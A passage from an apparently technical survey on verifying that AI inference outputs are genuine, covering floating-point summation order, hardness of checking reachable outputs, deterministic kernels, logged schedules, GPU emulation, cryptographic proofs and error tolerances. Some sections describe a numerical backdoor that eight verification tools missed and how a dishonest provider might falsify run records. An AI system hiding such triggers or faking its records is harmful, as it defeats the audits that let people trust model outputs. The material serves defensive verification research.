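They also gave a fast algorithm that comes reasonably close to the best order. It sorts the numbers, pairs large positive numbers with large negative ones so that they mostly cancel, and adds what is left in a balanced tree. Its worst-case error is at most 2(⌈log₂(n − 1)⌉ + 1) times the smallest possible, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 1,000 numbers, this factor is 22.

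This helps a programmer who wants an accurate total, but it doesn't help a verifier much. The theorem is about a bound on the error rather than the value the computer returns. A verifier also needs to know whether one particular output is reachable, and finding an order within a factor of 22 of the best doesn't answer that.

### Bounding what schedules can produce

A verifier might avoid the search by calculating limits on the reachable results. If y falls outside the limits, it is unreachable. Interval arithmetic is a common way to calculate them. It replaces each number with a range, and at every addition it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up.

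Szász and colleagues proved three propositions about how well this works for sums. The first, Proposition 6.1, is that the interval contains the exact total for any order of addition. If that order produces the smallest reachable result, the lower end of the interval is a valid lower limit for every other order. Likewise, if it produces the largest, the upper end is a valid upper limit.

An arbitrary order gives no such guarantee (Proposition 6.2). The paper's example adds 1, 1 and 2²⁴. Adding the ones first gives 2, and then adding 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ + 2. No rounding occurs, so the interval is the single point 2²⁴ + 2. But adding the ones to 2²⁴ one at a time gives 2²⁴, which lies outside the interval, so a verifier relying on that interval would classify an honest result as impossible.

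A natural next step is to find the order that gives the smallest result and calculate the interval for that order. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always give the smallest result (Proposition 6.3). With 2²⁴ and three copies of 1.25, starting with the large number gives 2²⁴ + 6, because each added 1.25 rounds up to 2. Adding the small numbers first gives 3.75, and the total rounds to 2²⁴ + 4.

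Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient rule exists. They hypothesise, but do not prove, that finding the order with the largest or smallest result is NP-hard, citing Kao and Wang's theorem about a very similar problem. The corresponding claim for whole networks follows from the 3-SAT network, whose largest reachable output is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't. This does not settle the conjecture for a single sum.

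They also tested eight existing tools for proving that a network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly. None covered every possible execution. The hardest test used the sum of 512 ones, a huge number and its negative. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if the huge number comes first, all the ones are lost and the result is 0, which activates a backdoor. All eight missed this backdoor, although they all found an easier one.

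The tools failed on the hardest backdoor, but none of the eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size in the experiment activated it either. It can be activated if the specification allows any order, but perhaps not on any system that a provider would use. The tools also failed a simpler test, in which the backdoor responded to switching between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, a change that is common in practice.

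### One input or many

Papers on neural network verification often say that the problem is NP-complete, but they usually mean the problem of deciding whether a property holds for every input in some region, which is different from deciding membership. An example is whether every image within a small distance of a photograph of a stop sign gets the label "stop sign". Szász and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that this problem is NP-complete, while Wurm classifies it as coNP-complete. The two classifications are compatible because deciding whether some input breaks the property is a problem in NP, and deciding whether no input does is the opposite question.

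In those proofs, the problem is hard because there are many possible inputs, and the arithmetic is usually exact. With exact arithmetic and a single input, one run of the network gives the answer. A verifier checking a provider's output has a single input, so these theorems do not show that its task is hard, and deciding membership is hard entirely because of the schedule.

The two difficulties can also occur together. Szász and colleagues define verification of a deployed network as showing that a property holds for every input in a region and for every output the deployment can give on each of those inputs. A safety engineer certifying a network before use faces both difficulties, while someone checking one finished answer has to account only for the schedule.

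### Hard in the worst case

NP-hardness describes only the worst case. The 3-SAT networks are far from typical, because they use weights that nobody would choose for an ordinary purpose and need a specification that permits a vast number of orders. A trained network running on a standard library could be much easier to check, but no theorem guarantees this.

Until recently, theorists would have drawn the stronger conclusion from the 3-SAT network that deciding membership takes exponential time in the number of switching neurons. This would follow from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c greater than 0.

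The hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes the algorithm with which OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is 2 raised to a constant multiple of

n × log log n / √(log n).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) approaches zero as n grows, so for any c > 0, the running time is below 2ᶜⁿ once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Both algorithms can also count how many settings of the variables satisfy the formula.

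None of this makes membership easier to decide in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every possibility only on formulas with at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't automatically give a faster algorithm for membership. The construction above turns formulas into networks, but to use the new algorithm, a verifier would have to turn a network into a formula, which could add a great many variables. Fortnow makes this point about subset sum, where the best algorithms still take roughly the square root of 2ⁿ steps. He also notes that the consequences of the hypothesis could be true even though the hypothesis is false. Deciding membership may therefore need exponential time in the worst case, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis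 can no longer support that claim.

Whether membership has a polynomial-time algorithm depends on P versus NP, which is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026), Fortnow calls the question the biggest open problem in mathematics and doesn't expect AI to settle it soon.

### When there are few schedules

The search is easy if the verifier knows that only a few schedules are possible. If there are K, it can run the model once under each and compare each result with y. For example, if the hardware and software are fixed and the batch size stayed constant at some value from 1 to 64, the verifier can decide membership with at most 64 reruns.

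The number of schedules grows quickly when the choices are independent. A network is a chain of operators, which are steps such as a matrix product or an attention calculation. If the provider's software can choose between K kernels at each of L operators, there are Kᴸ combinations. With 4 kernels and 36 operators, that is about 4.7 × 10²¹. A verifier rerunning the network a million times a second would need about 150 million years to try them all. In text generation, the batch size can also change from one token to the next, so the number of combinations multiplies with each token.

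A provider can remove this explosion by committing to its intermediate values. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each value, which it can't later match with any other value. When the verifier asks, the provider reveals each operator's input and output. The verifier then runs each operator separately on the revealed input, using each of the K kernels, and checks whether any result matches the revealed output.

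This takes K × L operator checks, or 144 in the example. They take about as much computation as 4 complete reruns, because running every operator once is one run of the network. If every operator has a matching kernel, those kernels together form a permitted schedule that leads from x to y, so y is admissible. An honest provider always passes, because the kernels it used will match.

In the 3-SAT network, the outputs of the switching neurons are the values of the variables. A provider that reveals these outputs also reveals a solution to the formula, which is easy to check.

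Revealing intermediate values helps only if each operator has few enough possibilities to check. If the specification lets a single operator add thousands of numbers in any order, the verifier still has the same problem on a smaller scale. It would need the order of addition for that operator too, or a rule that permits only a few orders.

### Proving an output possible or impossible

An honest provider that kept a record of its schedule can always prove that its output is admissible. The verifier doesn't need to trust the provider or know how the provider's system chose that schedule.

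Proving fraud is much harder, because a failed rerun rules out only one schedule. In the five-number example, 8 of the 105 orders give 3. A verifier that tried 20 orders at random would fail to reproduce an honest 3 about one time in five.

Deciding whether y is inadmissible is a coNP problem, and some inadmissible outputs may have no short proof that they are inadmissible. If every inadmissible output had such a proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, because membership is NP-complete. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

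In many cases, a short proof can show that an output is impossible. In the subset-sum construction, no result can be greater than the total of the small numbers, so any larger output is impossible. More generally, an error bound that holds for every order of addition can rule out any output that is too far from the exact answer. The difficult cases are outputs within the bound that no schedule produces.

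If the provider has committed to intermediate values, a failed check can also prove that its account of the run is false. When one operator's revealed output doesn't match that of any permitted kernel, the run the provider described did not follow the specification. That may be all the verifier needs in a dispute, though it doesn't show that y is inadmissible, because some other schedule might still have led to y.

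The same hardness can also hinder a dishonest provider. Suppose a provider runs a cheaper model and later has to produce a schedule under which the agreed model would have given the same output. Finding such a schedule could require a huge search, and usually there may be none. But NP-hardness alone doesn't guarantee this protection, because it only means that some cases are hard. The provider has some control over which cases come up and needs to solve only the easy ones.

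## Getting back to an exact comparison

The verifier can avoid the membership problem if it has only one schedule to check. The provider can either use the same schedule for every run or log the schedule each run used. The verifier then repeats the run with that schedule and compares the bits.

### Kernels that ignore the batch

A kernel is batch-invariant if a user's result doesn't depend on how many requests share the batch. It splits sums the same way at every batch size. The simplest approach is not to split them at all, but this leaves cores idle when the batch is small.

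*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding numbers in a fixed order can be fast. Adding 4,096 numbers takes 4,095 additions in any order. With a running total, each addition has to wait for the one before, but in a balanced tree, no addition has to wait for a chain of more than 11 others. Yang, Deng and colleagues built a balanced tree into the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. The tree depends on each number's position in the list, and the compiler can still spread the numbers over the chip in any way. On two recent Nvidia GPUs, 19 of 27 kernels ran within 10% of the speed of versions that could add in any order.

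According to Cankaya, Thinking Machines Lab's early batch-invariant kernels reduced throughput by about 20%. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured larger losses in *LLM-42*. On one matrix multiplication from an 8-billion-parameter model, cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed-source matrix library, peaked at 527 trillion operations a second, while the batch-invariant kernel peaked at 194. Some of that gap has little to do with determinism, because the batch-invariant kernel also lacked newer hardware features that cuBLAS uses. Cankaya also notes that DeepSeek, in its technical report on its V4 models, claims minimal overhead for its batch-invariant kernels and negligible overhead for token-by-token generation. The 20% loss therefore looks more like a result of immature software than an unavoidable effect of determinism.

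One request that needs a reproducible answer can also slow down the other requests in its batch. SGLang, a popular open-source serving engine, has a deterministic mode that applies to the whole batch. When Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests, one of which needed a reproducible answer, throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second.

### Checking tokens before release

LLM-42 lets the provider generate quickly and correct the result afterwards. This works because most kernels use the same reduction order whenever their inputs have the same shape.

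The engine first generates a few dozen tokens with ordinary kernels, in whatever batch is convenient. It then feeds those tokens through the model again in a checking pass that always has the same shape, with padding if the text runs short. If every token matches the checking pass, the engine releases them all. If the first token matches but the second doesn't, the engine releases the first, replaces the second with the token from the checking pass and discards the rest. It also overwrites the attention values stored during the first run, because small errors in them could change later tokens. Every pass yields at least one new token, so generation always advances.

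Larger windows use the GPU more efficiently but waste more work after a mismatch. Gond and colleagues recomputed about 7% of tokens with windows of 32 tokens and 46% with windows of 256. They solved this by checking small windows from several requests in one pass. With eight windows of 64 tokens, recomputation stayed between 0 and 11% across eight workloads, even when every request needed a reproducible answer. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens a second.

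Every released token matches the output of a pass of known shape, so an outside verifier with the same hardware and software should also be able to replay a finished text in windows of that shape and get the same tokens. It wouldn't need to know anything about the provider's batches.

### What a deterministic mode has to cover

Besides varying the batch size, servers may process a long prompt in chunks, reuse stored results from an earlier request, or delete those results and compute them again. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism in a way that covers all these cases. Inference is deterministic if any two runs with the same model, deployment, prompt and starting state for the random sampler produce bit-for-bit identical logits and the same tokens at every position that both runs reach.

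They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. One test especially relevant to a verifier compares the logits from generating a text with the logits from reading the same text back in. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched at all 384 positions, but one SGLang configuration matched at only 3. On Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic configuration they tried failed some comparisons of every kind. One cause was an attention kernel whose variant depends on the longest text in the batch. Because of these mismatches, a verifier that expected exact matches from any mode labelled "deterministic" would have accused honest providers.

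Vosti is also the name of an engine that Qin and colleagues built to meet the definition. It picks its kernels once, based on the model and the hardware, and never changes them in response to load. It reuses stored results only when the opening tokens are exactly the same.

The proof that Vosti meets the definition has two parts. The first uses a proof checker called Verus to confirm that the engine always gives each kernel the right inputs for a request, however it batches requests and stores or deletes data. It assumes that a kernel's result for one request depends only on that request's inputs. The second part proves this assumption by comparing two runs of the same kernel, such as one with a full batch and one with a single request, and showing that both perform the same operations in the same order on the request they share. Together, the two parts give an argument by induction, in which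 equal tokens lead to equal logits, which lead to an equal next token, and so on.

Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof still depends on the Triton compiler, the GPU and the link between the two parts being correct, and it covers one fixed deployment at a time. Determinism also does not imply correctness. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy the definition. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' default modes.

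The single-pass replay described earlier takes little compute, but with most engines its logits differ slightly from those computed during generation. With an engine like Vosti, which computes the same logits when generating and when reading back, the verifier can replay a whole answer in one pass and still require identical bits.

### EigenAI: one environment and one hash

*EigenAI* describes a complete service based on exact comparison. Each request specifies the GPU type, the driver version, the settings for choosing words, the random seed and a hash of the software container. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if any bit of the data changes. The provider signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and publishes it with an encrypted copy of both. If someone disputes the result, a committee of verifiers reruns the request and votes on whether the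 new output matches the provider's byte for byte. The result stands if two thirds agree that it does, and otherwise the provider loses a deposit.

The engine's own matrix kernels add numbers in a fixed binary tree and never use atomic additions. Some operations still use cuBLAS, with its deterministic settings switched on.

To test this, the EigenAI team ran 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two separate H100 machines and hashed the prompt, logits and tokens together. The hashes matched in all 10,000 runs. Including the logits makes the test stricter than comparing texts, since most rounding differences don't change the text. The hashes also matched when other jobs competed for the GPU and when the batch size changed by 20% in either direction. That range is narrow compared with a busy server, where batches can vary from one request to hundreds.

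No runs matched between an A100 and an H100. The logits differed by only about 10⁻⁷, but even a small difference changes the hash. *EigenAI* therefore requires a separate pool of verifiers for each GPU generation.

The deterministic engine took about 1.8% longer than one using the standard kernels. Faulty memory also caused mismatches, which the team dealt with by turning on error correction. Without it, an honest provider with a bad memory chip could lose its deposit.

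### Agreement between different chips

Gensyn, a company that builds decentralised computing networks, wants providers with different GPUs to get the same bits. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents the company's library of reproducible operators, RepOps. The GPU can compute the entries of a matrix product in parallel, because they don't affect each other, but RepOps adds the products within each entry one at a time in a fixed order. It also has its own versions of functions such as exponentials and sines.

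Verde uses this agreement to settle disputes with little computation. A client gives the same job to two providers. If their outputs differ, each sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operator, and a referee finds the first operator where the hashes disagree. If the providers disagree about which operator comes next, the referee can check the model's description. If they disagree about an input, the referee can trace it to the weights or an earlier output. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee runs that single operator. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

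The client gets the right answer if at least one provider is honest, but at least two must run the computation. Gensyn's library works only in FP32, because GPUs follow the common arithmetic standard less consistently at lower precision, and only on one GPU per provider. Gensyn uses the system in Judge, its service for evaluating AI outputs, according to its *Verde Verification System In Production*.

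In very low precision, adding in a fixed order doesn't make different chips agree, because manufacturers round the intermediate results differently. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the rounding. It uses MXFP4, a format that gives each number 4 bits and each block of 32 numbers a shared power-of-two scale. Every entry in a row is then a whole number times one common power of two. GPUs usually add the products in FP32, which holds every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If the absolute values of the products total less than 2²⁴, no partial sum needs rounding, and every order gives the same result.

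Adding up all those absolute values would take as much work as the multiplication itself, so CertiSum starts with a cheaper upper limit. For rows a and b, the total can't exceed any of these:

- (sum of |a|) × (largest |b|)
- (largest |a|) × (sum of |b|)
- √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

With a = (3, −2, 5) and b = (1, 4, −2), the three limits are 40, 35 and about 28.2, while the absolute values of the products actually total 3 + 8 + 10 = 21. The software computes each row's statistics once and reuses them for every product involving that row. If the limit is too high, it tries tighter ones, and if those are also too high, it recomputes the sum exactly. In a training run on an 8-billion-parameter model, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of the sums in matrix products. The switch in the 3-SAT network, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, would fail the test because the absolute values of its terms total more than 2²⁵.

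CertiSum gives the same sum under every permitted order of addition, so the admissible set has one element. Even atomic additions would not change the sum. Steps outside the sums, such as exponentials, must still be defined identically on every chip.

Rhyner and colleagues trained the model for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia GPUs and got identical bits throughout. Their inference test was smaller, with 32 questions, 64 tokens per answer and only AMD hardware. They ran each question both alone on one GPU and in a batch of four spread over four GPUs, then compared the answers. All 32 answers stayed the same with CertiSum, but all of them changed with ordinary sums in the same 4-bit format.

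### What a fixed schedule costs

| Method | Reported cost | Baseline | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 24–36% less throughput | SGLang's default mode | Gond and colleagues |
| LLM-42, with 1 request in 11 reproducible | About 2% less throughput | SGLang's default mode | Gond and colleagues |
| Pinned environment on H100s | 1.8% more latency | Standard matrix kernels | *EigenAI* |
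| RepOps, 8-billion-parameter model | 98% more inference time | PyTorch in FP32 | Arun and colleagues |
| Exact sums in MXFP4 | 11.8–60.5% longer training steps on larger inputs | Same format with ordinary sums | Rhyner and colleagues |

The baselines differ too much to rank the methods. For example, RepOps looks better here than it would in production, because providers normally run language models in 16 bits or fewer, which is much faster than FP32. But the figures suggest that reproducibility on one type of GPU can add little overhead, while agreement across different types still adds a good deal.

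### Recording the schedule instead

If the provider records what varied, it doesn't have to change its kernels. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed an early scheme of this kind for training in 2024. As Arun and colleagues describe it, the provider computes in 64-bit precision and rounds each result to 32 bits. Two different GPUs will nearly always round to the same number, but occasionally a result is so close to a rounding boundary that tiny errors make them round differently. For example, if they were rounding to whole numbers, a GPU with 2.4999 would get 2 and one with 2.5001 would get 3. The provider logs which way it rounded in the close cases, and the verifier rounds the same way.

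For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the log was 18 MB per training step, and training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. Arun and colleagues object that the scheme assumes, without any guarantee, that all errors stay within the extra bits.

A much smaller record is enough for inference. Cankaya needed only the batch size at each step and the fixed details of the hardware, weights and software, including the compressed format of the weights and the versions of the attention and compression libraries. The experiments used unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software with no determinism settings, mostly on texts of about 10,000 tokens.

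An exact match doesn't require identical hardware. The H200 and two versions of the older H100 all produced bit-for-bit identical outputs, because they share a circuit design. Putting whole layers on different GPUs also didn't change the outputs, since the GPUs then only pass numbers to each other.

Recording the conditions of a run doesn't help with atomic additions, the only source of true randomness Cankaya found, because their order changes even when every condition is the same. Cankaya traced the variation in Kimi K2 Thinking to atomic additions in the step that unpacks its compressed weights. The provider has to replace any kernel that uses atomic additions.

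Recording the batch size usually takes one integer per forward pass. But some engines process one user's prompt and generate another user's answer in the same pass. These engines also have to log whether each request was processing a prompt or generating an answer, and how long its text was.

The provider can keep a hash of one result from late in the computation, such as the last layer's output at the final token, instead of storing the network's internal values. One late result is enough because nearly any earlier discrepancy would change it.

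With ordinary kernels, an exact replay takes the verifier more work than a single-pass replay, because the verifier has to reproduce each generation step in its original shape. In Cankaya's tests, the rounding differences from processing the text in one pass completely masked the effect of the batch size.

### Emulating a GPU on a CPU

A verifier may not have the provider's type of GPU, or may not trust it. Cankaya therefore wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs.

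The emulator first has to imitate the circuit that multiplies small blocks of a matrix, using a different profile for each chip generation. On an A100, this circuit lines up several products with the largest one, cuts off the bits that fall outside a 26-bit window and adds what is left as integers. GPUs also have special circuits for exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. Cankaya tried every possible 32-bit input to the exponential circuit and stored the results in a 4-gigabyte table. The emulator also has to copy the order in which each kernel combines blocks, and the places where the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one step with a single rounding.

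The tests used Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. In the feed-forward part of a layer, the emulator matched every intermediate value on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. In the attention part, it matched all 71 million values that Cankaya compared for a 4,000-token text. A full run through the model matched on an A100, but only for texts of 32 and 250 tokens. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or AMD chips, although Cankaya argues that the experts involve no new kinds of arithmetic.

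One mismatch remained. For a 100-token text on an H100, cuBLAS switched to a proprietary kernel whose order of operations Cankaya had not worked out, and 37.9% of the values from one matrix product were wrong. The mismatch was gone at 250 tokens.

Emulation is slow, but a verifier doesn't have to check everything. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about three large server processors for the basic arithmetic alone. Imitating the rounding as well would probably take at least ten times as many.

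### Reading the order out of a closed library

A verifier can often work out a hidden reduction order by giving the library carefully chosen numbers. Yang and colleagues use a large number L, its negative and a number r so small that adding it to L changes nothing. In one of their set-ups, L is 1,024 and r is 2⁻¹⁵. All the other terms are zero.

Suppose the library splits a sum into parts, adds up each part and then combines the totals. Suppose also that r is in the first position, and L and −L are next to each other further along. If all three are in the same part, r is lost to rounding when it is added to L, and adding −L then gives 0. If L and −L are together in a later part, they cancel there, and the output is r. Moving the pair along one position at a time shows where each part ends.

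For one sum of 576 terms, numbered from 0, the outputs showed that the library had split the sum into three parts of 192 terms. The output was 0 with L at any position from 1 to 191. From position 192, the start of the second part, it was r, except at position 383, where it was 0. There, L was the last term of the second part and −L was the first term of the third.

This gives the order for only one of an unlimited number of matrix shapes. But cuBLAS uses a finite number of methods, so Yang and colleagues could build a table of them. They wrote Triton kernels that follow the same orders and tested them on 110,813 random shapes. The outputs matched those of cuBLAS bit for bit on all but 60 shapes, where a cuBLAS bug drops the end of very long sums.

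With such a table, a verifier can rebuild a closed library's arithmetic without seeing its code. But a new version of the library may need a new table, and a provider's private kernels would need tables of their own.

### Missing and false records

If the provider has lost its log of batch sizes but kept hashes of the logits from every step, the verifier can recover the sizes one step at a time by trying each possible size. With only a hash of the final result, the verifier would have to guess the whole sequence of sizes at once.

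A false record is harder to detect. A provider might report a batch of four when it actually ran eight, to hide the other four requests. If the verifier replays the run on the same type of GPU, the bits will usually differ and reveal the false report, but neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give identical results. On a different type of GPU, the verifier is unlikely to detect the wrong batch size. When Cankaya replayed A100 runs on an H100, the wrong batch size changed the output no more than the change of hardware did. Larger deviations were still detectable. For example, using the wrong method of compressing the weights produced differences more than 20 times as large as the hardware's.

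Batch-invariant kernels make this problem worse for an inspector, who then can't infer the batch size from the output at all. Cankaya suggests that an agreement between governments might require kernels that are sensitive to whatever the inspectors want to monitor. A customer who only wants the right answer would prefer batch-invariant kernels.

### Cryptographic proofs

Every method so far requires someone other than the provider to rerun at least part of the model, and usually to have its weights. A cryptographic proof requires neither. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, runs the model and produces a proof that anyone can check later. A false claim has only a negligible chance of passing if the underlying cryptography is secure.

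To make such a proof, the provider writes the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications, and proves that all the values in it are consistent. The values belong to a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around at a prime number, as hours do on a clock. *Sable* uses a prime of about 2³¹. A dishonest provider could exploit the wrapping, because an equation can be true in the field but false for ordinary numbers. *Sable* therefore proves that no quantity in an equation gets large enough to wrap.

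Floating-point arithmetic is poorly suited to this system, so *Sable* replaces the model with one that uses only integers. The proof shows that y is the output of this integer version, but not whether a GPU running the original model could have produced y. The provider therefore has to serve the integer version to its users for the proof to apply to the model they got.

The integer version's outputs differ noticeably from the original's. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the BF16 original at 86.3% of positions. If positions were independent, 20 tokens in a row would agree only about 5% of the time. A text honestly generated by the original would therefore usually fail an exact comparison with the integer version. Accuracy falls less than this suggests. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, the integer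 versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals.

In principle, a proof could show membership in a GPU's admissible set, because the schedule is a certificate and proof systems can handle any claim that has one. But the circuit would be far larger, since it would have to reproduce every rounding step of the GPU and allow for every permitted order. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves responses from unmodified BF16 and FP8 serving, and reports no false rejections when calibrating its checks on five models. Checks that need calibration test whether values are close enough, which is also weaker than testing membership.

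Proofs now take much less work to produce. Arun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that proving a computation took at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. *Sable* takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a run of the model as its own engine takes to run it. On one workstation GPU, it proves 4,096 tokens of the 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, which costs about 6 cents. The best-known earlier system, zkLLM from 2024, took 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model when *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured it. Per parameter and token, *Sable* is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM.

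Anthropic's FlashProve handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion for each token. According to *Sable*, it processes about 111 tokens a second on one H100. That figure counts all the text the proof covers, but by default each proof checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage, and it doesn't check random sampling. Unlike *Sable*, FlashProve keeps the weights secret.

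Proofs are still slow without a GPU. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for 16 tokens of the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 526 seconds for a larger version. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports proving about 57 tokens a minute from a 0.27-billion-parameter model with a different set-up. Song's proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a GPU, so serving the original model unmodified currently means long proving times.

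## Accepting numerical results within a tolerance

A verifier that can't make exact comparison work can accept any output within a tolerance of its reference run. This takes one run of the model and one subtraction per number, no matter how many schedules are permitted.

In VNN-COMP, a contest for tools that prove properties of neural networks, a tool can show that a property fails by giving an input that breaks it. The organisers found that the same input could give a different output on different hardware, which might no longer break the property. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) therefore includes a second set of results that allows an error of 10⁻⁶.

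To choose a tolerance, the verifier needs to know how far rounding can move a result.

### How far rounding can move a sum

A floating-point addition or multiplication returns the exact result times 1 + δ, where |δ| is at most the unit roundoff u. In FP32, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

Most of a neural network consists of sums of products. In a sum of n products, rounding affects each product once when the computer multiplies, and then at most n − 1 more times as the additions proceed. In the worst case every rounding error pushes the total the same way. If the products are p₁, …, pₙ and nu is less than 1, the total is off by at most

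nu / (1 − nu) × (|p₁| + |p₂| + … + |pₙ|).

For 4,096 terms in FP32, nu is 2¹² × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹², so the factor in front is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

This bound holds for any order of addition, as Murray (2026) notes in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, so a verifier that uses it will never reject an honest provider because of reduction order. The reference run also has rounding errors, which could go in the opposite direction from the provider's, so the verifier must either double the tolerance or do the reference run in 64-bit arithmetic, where the run's error is negligible.

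However, the bound also allows many results that the computation could not produce. In the five-number example, the absolute values of 3, 5, 11, 2³⁰ and −2³⁰ total just over 2³¹, so the error from four additions is at most about 4 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2³¹ = 512. The exact total is 19, so the verifier would accept anything from −493 to 531, although only eight results are reachable. The bound grows with the absolute values, so it is loosest when large positive and negative numbers cancel.

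Rounding errors usually partly cancel. Someone who takes 4,096 steps, each forward or back at random, typically ends up about √4,096 = 64 steps from the start. If rounding errors behave the same way, the factor n × u shrinks to about √n × u. For 4,096 terms in FP32, this is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 64 times smaller than the worst case.

A verifier that knows the shape of the reduction tree can use a narrower tolerance. Hallman and Ipsen (2022), in *Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation*, replace n with the height h of the tree, which is the largest number of additions that any one term goes through. The worst-case error is then about hu and the typical error about √h × u. For 4,096 numbers, a running total has a height of 4,095 and a balanced tree has a height of 12. A specification that requires balanced trees therefore allows a worst-case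 tolerance about 340 times narrower than a running total would need.

*A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (Sao, Miniskar and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas that predict the typical error of a particular tree from the sizes of its partial sums. For 4,096 random numbers that average zero, the formulas predict that a running total has about 13 times the error of a balanced tree. If the average is far from zero, the ratio is about 26. For matrix multiplication, the predictions were within 3% of the measured errors.

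The random-walk model fails when a format is very coarse and all the numbers are positive. Adding 4,096 ones to a running total in BF16 gives 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Every addition after that has an error in the same direction. The worst-case formula doesn't apply either, because it requires nu, the number of terms times the unit roundoff, to be below 1, and here it is 16.

Rounding errors seem to add up instead of cancelling in real networks too. In *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference*, Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro (2026) emulated a small language model with only 6 significant bits in its feed-forward layers. Ordinary rounding raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to 2.21 times the full-precision value. When they instead rounded up or down at random, with odds that make the errors average zero, perplexity rose to only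 1.15 times that value. Random rounding makes larger individual errors, so the improvement most likely came from more of them cancelling. Adding in FP32, as GPUs usually do, avoids the worst of this problem.

### Worst cases through a deep network

A bound for one sum is easy to compute, but a verifier that compares only final outputs needs a bound for the whole network. Murray derives one for simple networks, layer by layer. If D is the largest possible error after a layer, then

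new D = α × old D + β.

Here β is the rounding error the layer adds, and α is roughly the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector.

The error bound grows too large to be useful because it is multiplied by α at every layer. Suppose the first layer has an error of 2⁻¹² and each of the next 36 layers can at most double it. The final bound is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, and a tolerance that large would accept any output. The actual error would be far smaller, because it would reach the bound only if it pointed in the direction that each layer stretches most at all 36 layers.

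Transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, have the same problem. Each block of a transformer adds its result to its input, so an error in the input passes through unchanged and the block can add an amplified copy of it. In *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) bound the error of a whole transformer. Their limit on the network's overall sensitivity is a product of factors, one for each block, and each factor is 1 plus a term for that block's own sensitivity. They describe worst-case bounds of this kind as conservative compared with averages.

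These bounds can greatly reduce how much a method is able to certify, even for small networks. Murray used them on six networks, all tiny compared with language models, to certify that no slight change to an image could alter the label a network gave it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the method certified 46.1% of images when it ignored rounding and 18.9% when it allowed for the worst case in FP32. Measuring part of the actual error, by comparison with a 64-bit run, raised this to 33.0%. On the other five networks, the share certified fell by between 0.2 and 6 percentage points. In FP16 the method certified nothing on any network.

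Measurements on a language model show much slower growth. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares BF16 and FP16 runs of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers. The distance between the two runs' internal values grew roughly linearly, from 0.002 after the first layer to 0.93 after the last, and never exceeded 1.3% of the size of the values. So the errors mostly added up from layer to layer rather than multiplying.

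### Calibrating TAO's tolerances

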